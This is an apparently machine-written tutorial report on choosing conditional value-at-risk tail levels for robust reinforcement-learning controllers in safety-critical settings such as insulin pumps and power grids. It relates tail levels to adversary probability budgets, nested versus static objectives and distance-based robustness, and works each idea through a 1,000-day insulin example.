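# Choosing tail-risk levels for worst-case robust policies in safety-critical control

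## The control problem, the tail average and the adversary

A controller is a device or program, such as a thermostat, that repeatedly measures a physical system and acts on it to keep it in a desired state. Control is called safety-critical when a bad run can cause serious harm, such as injuring a patient or blacking out a city. Some engineers use reinforcement learning, letting a computer find the controller's behaviour by trial and error in a simulator. The search usually aims for the best average result over all runs, but it can instead aim for the best average over the worst few per cent. Engineers then have to choose that percentage and justify the choice.

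An automated insulin pump is one example of safety-critical control. A sensor on the body of a person with diabetes reads glucose every few minutes, and software sets the next dose. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which does its damage mostly over years, while too much can push it low enough to cause seizures or unconsciousness the same night. Another example is the work of a grid dispatcher, the person or program that adjusts the output of power stations through the day so that supply meets demand and no line is overloaded.

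The same terms describe the pump and the grid. A *policy* is the rule the controller uses to choose an action from what it observes, such as a dose from recent glucose readings. An *episode* is one complete run of the system, such as a patient-day or a grid-week. The *loss* is a number that measures the harm in one episode, with higher values being worse. For the pump it might be minutes of dangerously low glucose, and for the grid, megawatt-hours of unserved demand. *Disturbances* are things the policy does not control, such as a skipped meal, a drifting sensor, a sudden drop in wind or a tree across a line. A half-trained policy could harm a patient, so designers train it on a *nominal model*, a simulator or set of fitted probabilities that generates disturbances about as often as its builders think they occur. The same policy meets different disturbances in different episodes, so its loss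 is a random quantity, Z.

### What an average hides

Suppose a designer runs an insulin policy through 1,000 simulated days. The patient has no minutes of dangerously low glucose on 950 days, 30 minutes on 40 days, and 120 minutes on 10 days. (These numbers are illustrative, not clinical data.) The mean loss is 2.4 minutes a day. A second policy that produces exactly three minutes every day has a higher mean, so training on the average would reject it, even though the first policy's worst days have two hours of low glucose.

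Averages make sense where good and bad runs can offset each other. A dispatcher who overpays for fuel one week can make up the loss by underpaying the next, but a later good run does not undo a patient's seizure. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, makes a similar distinction. He says expectations suit long-run operation in which ups and downs average out safely, but asks of a requirement such as the safety of a structure, "who would be satisfied with it only being fulfilled on the average?"

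Learning algorithms exploit this gap when the objective allows it. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) includes a betting game among its tests. The player starts with 16 tokens, bets six times and wins each bet with probability 0.8. The policy with the highest average return bets every token each time. It reaches 1,024 tokens if it wins all six bets, which happens in about 26% of games, and otherwise ends with nothing. The average final holding is still about 268 tokens because the wins are large enough to outweigh the losses.

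### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

A policy can be scored on only its worst episodes. The *tail level*, alpha, is the share of all episodes included in that score, so an alpha of 0.05 means the worst 5%.

*Value-at-risk* (VaR) at level alpha is the smallest loss that at most a share alpha of episodes exceed. Exactly 50 of the 1,000 days, or 5%, have any dangerous minutes, so VaR at 5% is 0. It is 0 even though ten of those days have two-hour lows, and it would still be 0 if those lows lasted ten hours each, because VaR marks where the tail begins and does not measure how large the losses in the tail are.

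*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst share alpha of episodes. Among 1,000 days, the worst 50 are 40 days with a loss of 30 minutes each and 10 days with a loss of 120 minutes each. Their losses total 2,400 minutes, so CVaR at 5% is 48 minutes. At 1%, the average covers only the ten worst days, and CVaR is 120 minutes.

| Tail level | Worst days averaged | VaR (minutes) | CVaR (minutes) |
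|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| 5% | 50 | 0 | 48 |
| 2% | 20 | 30 | 75 |
| 1% | 10 | 30 | 120 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 120 | 120 |

At a tail level of 100%, CVaR is the mean, 2.4. As alpha shrinks towards zero, CVaR rises to the worst loss that can occur. Alpha therefore sets how far the design moves from the average case towards the worst case.

In the 2% row, the tail is twenty days. Ten of them have 120 minutes, and the other ten come from the forty days with 30, so CVaR is (10 × 120 + 10 × 30) / 20 = 75. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, warn that the common textbook description of CVaR as the average of the losses beyond VaR is wrong in general. Here VaR is 30. The days strictly above 30 average 120 and the days at or above 30 average 48, so neither average gives the correct 75. The textbook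 description works when losses vary continuously, but a finite batch of simulated episodes always has lumps of probability at single values. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, give the exact rule for finite sets of scenarios, which is to split the lump at the boundary as above.

CVaR provably changes continuously with alpha, while VaR can jump. Tightening the level from 5% to 4.9% moves VaR from 0 to 30 minutes, but CVaR only from 48 to 48.4. This helps anyone who has to defend a particular percentage to a regulator, because a slightly different percentage would give nearly the same CVaR.

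CVaR's weakness relative to VaR is that it depends on the far tail, where the nominal model has the least evidence. If the simulator has the ten worst days lasting 120 minutes when they would really last 60, correcting the error lowers CVaR at 5% from 48 to 36 and halves CVaR at 1%, but leaves VaR unchanged at both levels. Sarykalin and colleagues argue that VaR therefore has statistically steadier estimates and can do better on new data when the tail is poorly modelled. Their case comes mostly from finance, where a portfolio can recover from an extreme loss. In safety-critical control, the aim is to prevent extreme losses, so a measure that disregards them is hard to justify, and the sensible response to a doubtful tail model is to improve it.

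### The minimisation formula

Averaging the worst 50 days out of 1,000 is easy once the days are in order. Training is harder, because every change to the policy reshuffles which days are the worst. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way around the sorting:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{w}\left\{\, w + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-w)^+\big] \right\}$$

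Here E is the average over episodes under the nominal model, and (Z − w)⁺ is the amount by which the loss exceeds w, or zero if it does not. For any loss level w, the formula adds w to 1/alpha times the average excess over w. At a tail level of 5%, 1/alpha is 20. CVaR is the smallest total that any choice of w can produce.

The tail average is the minimum, over w, of w plus 1/alpha times the average overshoot of the loss above w. Raising w by one minute adds one minute to the first term and reduces the second by the share of episodes with losses above w, divided by alpha. The total therefore falls while that share exceeds alpha and rises once it is below alpha, so it is lowest at VaR, where the share equals alpha. There, the second term is the average overshoot above VaR among the worst share alpha of episodes, and adding it to VaR gives the tail average.

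In the 1,000-day example, every w from 0 to 30 gives the minimum total of 48. At w = 0 the average overshoot is 2.4 minutes, and 20 × 2.4 = 48. At w = 30 only the ten worst days overshoot, by 90 minutes each, so the average over all days is 0.9 and the total is 30 + 20 × 0.9 = 48. The total is constant over this range because exactly 5% of the days lie above any w from 0 up to, but not including, 30. At w = 40 the total is 56. The minimum always equals the CVaR, but more than one w may reach it, and VaR is the lowest of these. A training program that reports its final w as "the VaR" can be off by 30 minutes here even if its CVaR is correct.

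This formula lets the designer minimise over the policy and w together, without first computing VaR. The designer estimates the expectation by averaging over simulated episodes. Rockafellar and Uryasev used this joint minimisation for investment portfolios, where the problem is convex and a standard solver finds the global minimum. When the policy is a neural network that doses insulin, the formula still holds, but finding the global minimum is no longer guaranteed.

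The objective here is *static* CVaR, which adds up the loss over each patient-day and then averages the worst share of these totals, so the tail consists of whole episodes. *Nested* CVaR takes a tail average at every step and is a different, usually harsher objective.

### Which way alpha runs

In this report, alpha is the size of the bad tail, so a smaller alpha is more cautious. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) uses alpha this way, as does much of the work on control. The finance literature mostly uses the complementary probability. Rockafellar and Uryasev write beta for the probability of staying below VaR and give 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the customary values. A beta of 0.95 corresponds to an alpha of 0.05, and their formula has 1/(1 − beta) where the one above has 1/alpha.

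The mix-up is easy to make and hard to notice. If a program expects the size of the tail and is given 0.95, it averages the worst 95% of days. For the 1,000 days, that average is 2.5 minutes, hardly different from the mean. Training will finish without an error, but the resulting policy will have almost no protection against the tail.

Sign conventions can also cause mistakes. Reinforcement learning usually scores episodes by return, where more is better, so the bad tail is the low one. Mead and colleagues define CVaR as the average of the lowest alpha fraction of returns and maximise it. Even careful papers sometimes mix up the conventions for costs and returns. Chow and colleagues describe VaR in words as the 1 − alpha quantile of a cost, but their formula gives the alpha quantile, which is correct for returns. For the 1,000 days at 1%, that formula would give 0, but the correct VaR is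 30. Their formula for CVaR is correct.

### The adversary

Every number so far assumes that the nominal model is right about how often things go wrong, which it will not be. One way to prepare for this is to design against an *adversary* that knows the policy and changes the disturbances to raise the expected loss. The designer then looks for the policy with the lowest expected loss under the adversary's most damaging changes. These changes must be limited, because otherwise the adversary would make every day the worst day. There are two quite different kinds of limit.

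One limit on the adversary is on probabilities. It may make some episodes more frequent and others less, but it can't multiply any episode's probability by more than a fixed factor, the *probability budget* eta. With a budget of 2, the adversary doubles the bad days: 80 with 30 minutes and 20 with 120, which leaves 900 clean ones out of 1,000. The mean rises from 2.4 to 4.8. Chow and colleagues study an adversary that multiplies the probabilities at each step of an episode by factors whose product must stay within the budget. They prove that the highest mean it can cause equals CVaR at a tail level of 1/eta.

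The other limit is on the size of each disturbance. The adversary may choose any disturbance within the limit, such as a sensor error of at most 10 mg/dL, as often as it likes and however improbable it is. Control theorists have worked with such *size-bounded perturbations* for decades.

The size limit and the probability budget protect against different things, and neither is simply stricter than the other. Suppose the nominal model gives a one-in-a-billion chance that the glucose sensor reads 10 mg/dL too high at every reading of a day. The size-bounded adversary can make this happen every day, while an adversary with a probability budget of 20 can only raise the chance to twenty in a billion, which hardly matters. Now suppose the sensor is off by 60 mg/dL on one day in a thousand. That error exceeds the size limit, so a policy trained under the limit never encounters it, but the adversary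 with the probability budget can make it happen on one day in fifty. No probability budget can produce an event that has zero probability in the nominal model, because the budget only multiplies nominal probabilities.

Pure size limits on disturbances have a reputation for being too cautious. Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues argue in *A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach for Safety of Stochastic Dynamic Systems* that nature is not usually adversarial, since most storms do not cause major floods. Rockafellar notes that a design that can survive every conceivable storm or earthquake may not exist. A third approach trains a second program to act as the opponent, but Mead and colleagues note that it is hard to say how cautious the resulting policy is. A tail level at least expresses the degree of caution as a number.

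### The order of the decisions

Someone, such as a regulator, a standards body or the operator, must first decide how much harm is tolerable and in what unit. This threshold is a separate choice from the tail level. Chapman and colleagues keep the two apart in their example of a stormwater pond that overflows at 5 feet. Their loss is how far the highest water level in a run is above or below that mark, and they compute the starting levels from which some policy can keep CVaR at a chosen alpha under a chosen limit. Lowering either alpha or the limit shrinks this set of starting levels.

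After setting the threshold, the designer has to choose a tail level, because the same policy can pass at one level and fail at another. If the limit on dangerously low glucose is 60 minutes, the policy in the 1,000-day example passes at the 5% level, where its CVaR is 48 minutes, and fails at the 2% level, where its CVaR is 75 minutes. In theory, the tail level determines the adversary's budget, but the designer still has to check whether real disturbances deviate further from the nominal model than that budget allows, and lower the tail level if they do. The training objective is defined only after these steps.

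The last step is to check the policy on many episodes that were not used in training. In the example, CVaR at 1% is calculated from only ten of the 1,000 days. If the simulator had drawn seven two-hour days instead of ten, the same policy would have scored 93 minutes instead of 120.

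## How a tail level translates into an adversary's budget

A policy's average loss over its worst 5% of episodes equals its expected loss against an adversary that can make any episode up to twenty times as likely as it is in the simulator. The 1,000-day example shows why the two are equal.

Each simulated day has a probability of 0.1%. With a budget of 20, the adversary can raise any day's probability to 2%, but it has to take the extra probability from other days. It does the most damage by putting 2% on each of the fifty worst days, which leaves none for the other 950. The ten days with 120 minutes of dangerously low glucose then hold 20% of the probability, and the forty days with 30 minutes hold 80%. The expected loss is 0.2 × 120 + 0.8 × 30 = 48 minutes, which is the CVaR at 5%.

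The general statement is the *dual form* of CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}[\xi Z]\qquad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\xi\le\tfrac{1}{\alpha},\quad \mathbb{E}[\xi]=1$$

Here ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the factor by which the adversary multiplies the probability of each episode, and the condition E[ξ] = 1 makes the new probabilities add up to one. To see that the adversary can never exceed CVaR, take any permitted ξ and any loss level w:

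$$\mathbb{E}[\xi Z]=w+\mathbb{E}[\xi(Z-w)]\le w+\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-w)^+\big]$$

The inequality holds because ξ is always between 0 and 1/alpha. It holds for every w, including the one that minimises the right-hand side, and that minimum is CVaR by Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. To reach CVaR exactly, the adversary uses a factor of 1/alpha on losses above VaR, zero on losses below it, and whatever factor makes the probabilities sum to one on losses equal to VaR. At 2%, for instance, the ten worst days get a factor of 50 and account for half the probability. The forty 30-minute days get a factor of 12.5 and account for the other half, so the expected loss is 75 minutes.

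Some reinforcement learning work trains on CVaR mainly because of its dual form. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, argues that an adversary's distortion of the episode probabilities stands in for errors in the model. The argument holds for errors within the cap on that distortion. A tail level of 5% caps the distortion at a factor of twenty, so that level gives no assurance about the expected loss if some harmful kind of episode is thirty times as likely in the real world as in the simulator.

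### From whole episodes to single steps

Errors in a simulator usually lie in its steps. The sensor drifts more often than the simulator has it, or the wind drops faster. This is why the adversary of Chow and colleagues works on the transition probabilities, the chances of each next state of the system. If δ_t is its factor at step t, their result for a fixed policy is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/\eta}(Z)=\sup_{\delta_1\cdots\delta_T\le\eta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta}[Z]$$

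where the right-hand side is the highest expected loss the adversary can cause.

One direction of the proof is short. Let ξ be the product of the step factors in an episode. The adversary's probabilities must add up to one at every step, so its episode probabilities also add up to one, and E[ξ] = 1. Since ξ also lies between 0 and eta, it is one of the factors that the dual form permits at alpha = 1/eta, so the expected loss cannot exceed CVaR.

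For the other direction, start from the episode factor ξ that reaches CVaR and split it into steps. After a history h_t, meaning all the states up to step t, let M_t be the nominal average of ξ over every way the episode could continue. Then set

$$\delta_t=\frac{M_t}{M_{t-1}},\qquad M_t=\mathbb{E}[\xi\mid h_t]$$

The nominal average of M_t over the next state is M_{t−1}, so the factors M_t/M_{t−1} average to one at each step and the adversary's new probabilities are valid. Since M₀ = 1 and M_T = ξ, the product (M₁/M₀)(M₂/M₁)…(M_T/M_{T−1}) equals ξ, which is at most eta. If M_{t−1} is zero, the adversary has already given that history probability zero and can leave the later probabilities unchanged. An adversary that works step by step can therefore do everything that an adversary reweighting whole episodes can do, so the two sides are equal. Because this holds for each policy, the policy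 with the lowest CVaR also has the lowest worst-case expected loss.

This proof needs factors that depend on the whole history, but Chow and colleagues write theirs as depending only on the current and next states. Their proof treats every episode factor between 0 and eta as a product of such factors without showing that it can be written that way, and some cannot. Suppose a patient faces two nights, each with an even chance of a 30-minute low, and glucose is back to normal at noon in between, whatever happened on the first night. The total loss is 60 minutes with probability 25%, 30 minutes with probability 50%, and otherwise zero. At a tail level of 75%, chosen to keep the fractions easy, CVaR is (0.25 × 60 + 0.5 × 30) / 0.75 = 40 minutes, and the budget is 4/3.

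An adversary with a memory can raise the chance of a low on the first night from 1/2 to 2/3, a factor of 4/3. If the low happens, it leaves the chance of a low on the second night at 1/2. If not, it makes a low on the second night certain. The expected loss is 2/3 × 45 + 1/3 × 30 = 40 minutes. An adversary that sees only the noon state must use the same probability on the second night in both cases. Within the budget, its best choice is a 2/3 chance of a low on one night and 1/2 on the other, for an expected loss of 35 minutes.

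So the result holds when the factors may depend on history, and Grand-Clément (2026) states it in that form in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. A designer who trains with a budget of 20 against an adversary that cannot see the history gets less protection than a tail level of 5% implies. Letting the adversary see the history, or a sufficient summary of it such as the loss so far, fixes this.

### How the adversary spends its budget

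The budget left to the adversary is another such summary, and in the two-night example it is enough. Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021), in *ACREL*, train a second program as the adversary and give it the remaining budget as one of its inputs. After each step they update it by division:

$$\eta_{t+1}=\frac{\eta_t}{\delta_t(x_{t+1})}$$

After each event, the adversary's budget is divided by the factor by which it changed the probability of the outcome that occurred. Suppose the budget is 20 and a sensor fault has a 10% chance in the morning. If the adversary makes the fault certain, it multiplies the probability by 10, and the budget falls to 2. In the afternoon, unplanned exercise has a 25% chance, and the adversary doubles it to 50%. If the patient exercises, the budget falls to 1 and the adversary can do nothing more that day. If the patient does not, the adversary had lowered the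 probability of that outcome from 75% to 50%, a factor of 2/3, so the budget rises to 3.

The adversary can't exploit the growth in its budget, because its expected remaining budget, under its own probabilities, never exceeds its current one. In the afternoon, it gave even odds to remaining budgets of 1 and 3, which average 2, the budget it already had. Its budget grows only when something it had made less likely happens anyway.

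The tail level for the rest of the episode is the reciprocal of the remaining budget. Once an episode's loss exceeds VaR, every further minute of harm counts equally in CVaR, so the best policy from there on minimises the ordinary average loss. After good luck, the remaining budget is larger and the tail level smaller, so the policy should be more cautious than it was at the start.

At the extreme, the adversary gives some histories a probability of zero, and the rule then puts no limit on what it may do after them. Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2022), in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs*, point out that the method of Chow and colleagues consequently guards against the worst possible outcome in just those episodes that have gone well. Their small example has a 10% chance of reaching a bad branch and a tail level of 10%. The adversary makes the bad branch certain,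 and in the good branch the policy becomes as cautious as it can be, although nothing there need affect CVaR. Rigter and colleagues instead pick, among the policies with the lowest CVaR, the one with the lowest average loss. The average improved in all four of their test problems with no loss of CVaR. For a dispatcher this is money saved on calm days at no cost to protection on bad ones. (How to search for such policies, and a flaw in the value iteration of Chow and colleagues, belong to the discussion of training.)

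The adversary cannot make an event possible if its nominal probability is zero. Godbout and colleagues point this out for each step, and *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) notes it for whole episodes. The adversary therefore cannot change a deterministic step in the simulator. If the simulated pump always delivers exactly the dose the policy orders, training at any tail level, however small, won't prepare the policy for a blocked tube.

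An experiment by Chow and colleagues seems to contradict this. They planned a vehicle's route across a map of 3,312 cells with 80 obstacles, once to minimize average cost and once to minimize CVaR at a tail level of 0.11. They tested both policies on 400 runs, using maps in which each obstacle had a 50% chance of having shifted by one cell. The average-cost policy failed more than 120 times and the CVaR policy 5 times, while the CVaR policy's cost on successful runs was about 4% higher. An obstacle in a cell that was free on the training map has zero nominal probability, so the budget of about 9 does not cover it. The CVaR policy did well because it kept farther from all the obstacles to avoid the modelled risk of slipping sideways into one. That benefit came from the geometry of the task, and the equivalence does not guarantee it elsewhere.

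### Averaging the tail when the model may be wrong

A designer may want both things at once: a low average over the worst 5% of days, and a guarantee that this average stays low even if the simulator understates the frequency of bad days by up to a factor of four. The two requirements combine into a single smaller tail level:

$$\max_{Q\,:\,Q\le\eta P}\ \mathrm{CVaR}^{Q}_{\alpha}(Z)=\mathrm{CVaR}^{P}_{\alpha/\eta}(Z)$$

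P is the nominal model, and Q is any other set of episode probabilities in which no episode is more than eta times as likely as under P. With alpha = 5% and eta = 4, the tail level is alpha/eta = 1.25%.

Counting the 1,000 days confirms this. At 1.25%, the tail is 12.5 days, made up of all ten 120-minute days and two and a half of the 30-minute days, so CVaR is (10 × 120 + 2.5 × 30) / 12.5 = 102 minutes. Changing the model instead gives the same result. If 120-minute days are four times as common, there are 40 in every 1,000. The worst 5% is still 50 days, now made up of those 40 and ten 30-minute days, so CVaR is (40 × 120 + 10 × 30) / 50 = 102 minutes.

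The proof multiplies two caps. CVaR at alpha under Q scales probabilities by at most 1/alpha, and Q's probabilities are already at most eta times the nominal ones. The combined factor is at most eta/alpha, so the result cannot exceed the nominal CVaR at alpha/eta. To show that the adversary can reach this bound, let ζ (zeta) be any permitted factor up to eta/alpha. The adversary needs a model Q whose factor q averages one and lies between alpha × ζ and eta. Alpha × ζ averages alpha, which is at most one, and eta is at least one, so some blend of the two averages exactly one. Using that blend as q, the remaining factor ζ/q is at most 1/alpha, so the adversary reaches the bound.

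Under this rule, a safety case counts the same factor of 20 twice if it presents a 5% tail level as caution about bad luck and then again as robustness to a wrong simulator. Training at 5% uses a budget of 20. The designer can describe that budget as protecting the mean against a twenty-fold error in the simulator, as averaging over the worst 5% with no error, or as averaging over the worst 20% with a four-fold error. The budget doesn't cover the worst 5% together with any allowance for error.

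The eta in this rule applies to whole episodes, but model errors are often given per step. If a designer knows only that each step probability is within 1% of the truth, they cannot enter 1.01 as eta, because over the 288 five-minute steps of a day that error can compound to a factor of 1.01²⁸⁸, or about 17.6. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) studies a version with the same error limit for every state and action, and merges the permitted error with the CVaR factors into one larger set of distortions.

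### One budget for the episode or a new one at every step

Nested CVaR builds the compounding into the objective. Starting at the last step, it takes the tail average over the next outcome, adds the loss of the step before, takes the tail average again, and so on back to the first step. This gives the adversary a new budget of 1/alpha at every step, regardless of how much it used at other steps.

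A per-step level of 0.9 discards only the best tenth of outcomes at each step, but over 288 steps it lets the adversary multiply the probability of a single episode by up to (1/0.9)²⁸⁸, about 1.5 × 10¹³. A static tail level with the same cap would be less than one in ten trillion. Du, Wang and Huang (2022) find the same growth in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, where the probability of reaching a state can rise by a factor of up to 1/alpha raised to the number of steps before it.

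However, the maximum factor is a poor measure of how harsh the objective is, because few episodes receive it. Two hypothetical days of 288 steps illustrate this. On the first, each step adds a normally distributed loss, positive or negative, with a standard deviation of 1. On the second, each step has a 1% chance of adding one unit of harm.

| Simulated day | Mean loss | Static CVaR at 5% | Nested CVaR at 0.9 per step | Nested CVaR at 0.05 per step |
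|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise at every step | 0 | 35 | 56 | 594 |
| Rare harm, 1% per step | 2.9 | 6.8 | 3.2 | 58 |

At the same 5%, nested CVaR is many times the static value on both days, because it assumes that the bad luck continues all day. At 0.9 per step, the comparison depends on the day. On the noisy day, the nested objective is harsher than static CVaR at 5% and about equal to static CVaR at 0.1%. On the day with rare harm, it hardly differs from the mean, because a cap of 1.11 per step can only raise a 1% chance to 1.11%. A static adversary could apply its full factor of 20 at the few steps that matter. For a grid, where the danger is often a single line failure sometime in the week, a nested objective with a mild per-step level gives almost no protection, even though its compounded cap is enormous. There is no fixed conversion between the two kinds of level, so a designer switching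 between them should compare the resulting losses in simulation.

There is still a serious argument for nested CVaR: it ranks options the same way at every step. Suppose a patient has already had such a bad night that the episode is in the worst 5% whatever happens next. One option adds 20 more minutes of low glucose for certain. The other adds nothing with probability 90% and 150 minutes with probability 10%, for an average of 15. Static CVaR ranks the gamble higher because it compares only averages inside the tail. A clinician who recomputed CVaR at 5% at that point would get 20 minutes for the safe option and 150 for the gamble, and would choose the safe option. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, Gupta and Shao, 2024) calls a risk measure time-inconsistent when it ranks two prospects one way at one moment and the opposite way later. Static CVaR is time-inconsistent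 in this sense, so its best policy works as a commitment made at the start of the episode.

Du and colleagues argue that this makes static CVaR suitable for finance, where a bad situation means a higher cost, and nested CVaR suitable for safety-critical work, where it may mean irreparable damage. Their example is an unmanned helicopter whose sensors or controls may fail at any moment during flight. The policy must be able to survive the failure whenever it happens, and a good average over the worst flights does not ensure that.

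However, Haskell and colleagues report criticism that nested measures are hard to elicit from decision makers, interpret and justify, and that they can lead to overly conservative assessments. Chow and colleagues similarly object that the worst can happen at every step. Grand-Clément notes that a nested measure can depend on when information arrives, not only on the distribution of the total, which bears directly on the choice of a tail level. Suppose a two-hour low occurs on 25% of days. If a single event decides whether it occurs, nested CVaR at a level of 0.5 is 60 minutes. If it takes two events in succession, each with an even chance, nested CVaR at the same level is 120 minutes, although the daily losses have the same distribution.

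An auditor with a list of 1,000 daily losses can therefore compute static CVaR from it but not nested CVaR. This is a strong reason to state and check a limit per patient-day or per grid-week in static terms. The controller may still gamble in the middle of a bad night, which the designer can address by shortening the episode or adding a separate rule, such as stopping insulin delivery below a given glucose level. Grand-Clément's survey reports that, under fairly general assumptions, the mean and the worst possible outcome are the only coherent risk measures (the class that includes CVaR) that both depend on the distribution alone and rank options consistently over time.

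### Budgets in other units

A cap on a ratio of probabilities is one way to express a simulator's error, but statistical comparisons of two models more often report a distance between them. Each common distance has its own worst-case formula. The last column below applies these formulas to the 1,000 days, using illustrative budgets.

| Budget | What it limits | Worst expected loss | Example (minutes) |
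|---|---|---|---|
| Factor eta | How much more likely any one episode can become | CVaR at 1/eta | 48 for eta = 20 |
| Kullback–Leibler, κ | The average logarithm of the factor | Entropic value-at-risk at e^−κ | 93 for κ = 3.0 |
| Total variation, r | The share of probability moved | r × maximum loss + (1 − r) × CVaR at 1 − r | 8.4 for r = 5% |
| Wasserstein, radius d | The average distance that disturbances move | At most the mean + L × d | 4.4 for d = 1 mg/dL |

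The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* averages the logarithm of the factor ξ over the adversary's own probabilities. The worst expected loss under a limit on it is the *entropic value-at-risk* (EVaR), which Grand-Clément gives for returns and which for losses reads

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\lambda(Z)=\inf_{\theta>0}\frac{1}{\theta}\left\{\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta Z}\big]+\ln\frac{1}{\lambda}\right\},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\kappa}$$

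If no factor exceeds 20, the average logarithm cannot exceed ln 20, or about 3.0. EVaR at 5% therefore covers every reweighting that CVaR at 5% covers, and more. On the 1,000 days, EVaR is 93 minutes and CVaR is 48, because the EVaR adversary can make two-hour days 76 times as common and keep the average logarithm down by making clean days less common. For this particular loss, EVaR at 5% equals CVaR at about 1.4%, but the equivalent CVaR level would differ for another loss. The EVaR budget is convenient because it adds up over time. An expected divergence of 0.01 at each of 288 steps makes 2.88 for the day, which corresponds to EVaR at 5.6%.

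*Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event, and equals the share of probability that must move to turn one model into the other. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves the formula in the table. The adversary moves a share r of the probability from the mildest episodes to the worst one, leaving the worst 1 − r of the nominal distribution in place. With r at 5% and a largest possible loss of two hours, the worst expected loss in the example is 0.05 × 120 + 2.4 = 8.4 minutes. But the maximum is taken over all possible disturbances, including any to which the simulator gives zero probability. If a whole day of low glucose is physically possible, the maximum is 1,440 minutes and the worst expected loss is 74.4 minutes. A total-variation adversary can therefore use events that no CVaR level can include, and the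 result depends almost entirely on the largest loss the designer believes is possible.

The *Wasserstein distance* measures how far, on average, one would have to shift the disturbances of one model to reproduce the other. It suits errors of size, such as a sensor that reads a little higher than the simulator assumes. Suppose the loss is L-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most L for each unit of change in the disturbance. Then for any model within radius d,

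$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^{Q}(Z)\le\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^{P}(Z)+\frac{L\,d}{\alpha}$$

The proof again uses the minimisation formula. For any fixed w, the overshoot (Z − w)⁺ changes no faster than the loss does, so its average changes by at most L × d, and the formula multiplies that average by 1/alpha. *Shift-Aware Gaussian-Supremum Validation for Wasserstein-DRO CVaR Portfolios* (2025) proves the bound this way for investment portfolios. *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (2019) gives the general version, for two loss distributions a given distance apart.

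Suppose one mg/dL of sensor bias adds at most two minutes of low glucose, and the average bias in the field differs from the simulator's by one mg/dL. The mean loss then rises by at most two minutes, but CVaR at 5% can rise by 40, from 48 to 88, because the adversary can add a bias of 20 mg/dL on 5% of days and none on the others. Halving the tail level doubles the bias it can add on each of those days. Errors in the sensor model therefore matter more at smaller alpha, and a designer who lowers alpha without improving the model may gain less protection than expected. The bound also requires a finite L. If a controller shuts down at a threshold, a tiny change in a reading can cause a large change in loss, and the bound may be useless for such a policy.

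### Why a limit on size has no equivalent tail level

Many designs use none of these distances and instead require the policy to cope with any sensor error up to 10 mg/dL, or any gust up to a given force. No alpha corresponds to such a requirement, because CVaR depends on how often errors of each size occur, while the worst loss within a size limit does not. For example, making large errors rarer in the simulator lowers CVaR but does not change the worst loss within the limit.

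For a single policy, trial and error can sometimes find a tail level that matches the adversary's budget. If the worst error within 10 mg/dL causes 75 minutes of low glucose under the policy in the 1,000-day example, that equals the policy's CVaR at 2%. But the policy that produces exactly three minutes of low glucose every day has a CVaR of 3 minutes at every tail level, so if the worst permitted error causes 20 minutes, no tail level matches.

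A size limit can be related to a tail level once the designer places a probability distribution on the errors inside the limit. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) uses such a distribution to train predictors that tolerate most, but not necessarily all, perturbations of their input. As alpha shrinks towards zero, CVaR under the distribution approaches the worst case within the limit, provided the distribution reaches every part of the permitted range.

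Where a given alpha falls on that scale depends on the distribution of biases, which the limit does not specify. Suppose a bias that lasts all day adds 12 minutes for each mg/dL above zero, so the worst case at 10 mg/dL is 120 minutes. If all biases between −10 and 10 mg/dL are equally likely, CVaR at 5% is 114 minutes. If the density instead peaks at zero bias and falls linearly to zero at ±10 mg/dL, CVaR at 5% is 95 minutes. Both distributions satisfy the same requirement of "at most 10 mg/dL".

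A designer can protect a controller against both random conditions and bounded sensor error without converting one protection into the other. The designer scores each simulated episode by the highest loss that any sensor error within the limit could produce, then takes CVaR of those scores over the random meals, exercise and weather. The tail level sets how unlucky a day to plan for, separately from the limit on sensor error. This method requires a search for the worst error in every simulated episode, which multiplies the computation needed for training.

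## From an acceptable-risk threshold to a tail level

Regulators, standards bodies and operators seldom state a limit as a tail level. They name an event, such as a cut in electricity supply, and say how often it may happen, usually over a year or a decade. The designer has to turn that statement into a percentage of episodes before training can start. The conversion takes four steps:

1. Name the harm, the loss above which it counts as harm, and the period and population that the limit covers.
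2. Convert the limit to a rate per episode.
3. Choose alpha, and the loss that CVaR at that alpha must stay below.
4. Work out what the choice implies: how often the loss could still pass the threshold, by how much, and what adversary's budget comes with it.

The first step is harder than it seems because the same threshold can imply very different numbers of events. On a national grid, "once in 30 years" means one event for all users together. For an insulin pump, it could mean once in 30 years for each patient, so a maker with 100,000 users would expect about nine events every day.

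### What a limit on the tail average guarantees

A limit on how often the loss may pass a threshold z is a *chance constraint*. A limit on CVaR always provides one:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)\le z\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{P}(Z>z)\le\alpha$$

At most a fraction alpha of episodes have a loss above VaR, and CVaR is never lower than VaR. So if CVaR is at most z, VaR is too, and at most a fraction alpha of episodes have a loss above z. The policy from the 1,000-day example has a CVaR of 48 minutes at the 5% level, so at most 5% of its days can have more than 48 minutes of dangerously low glucose, though the actual share is 1%.

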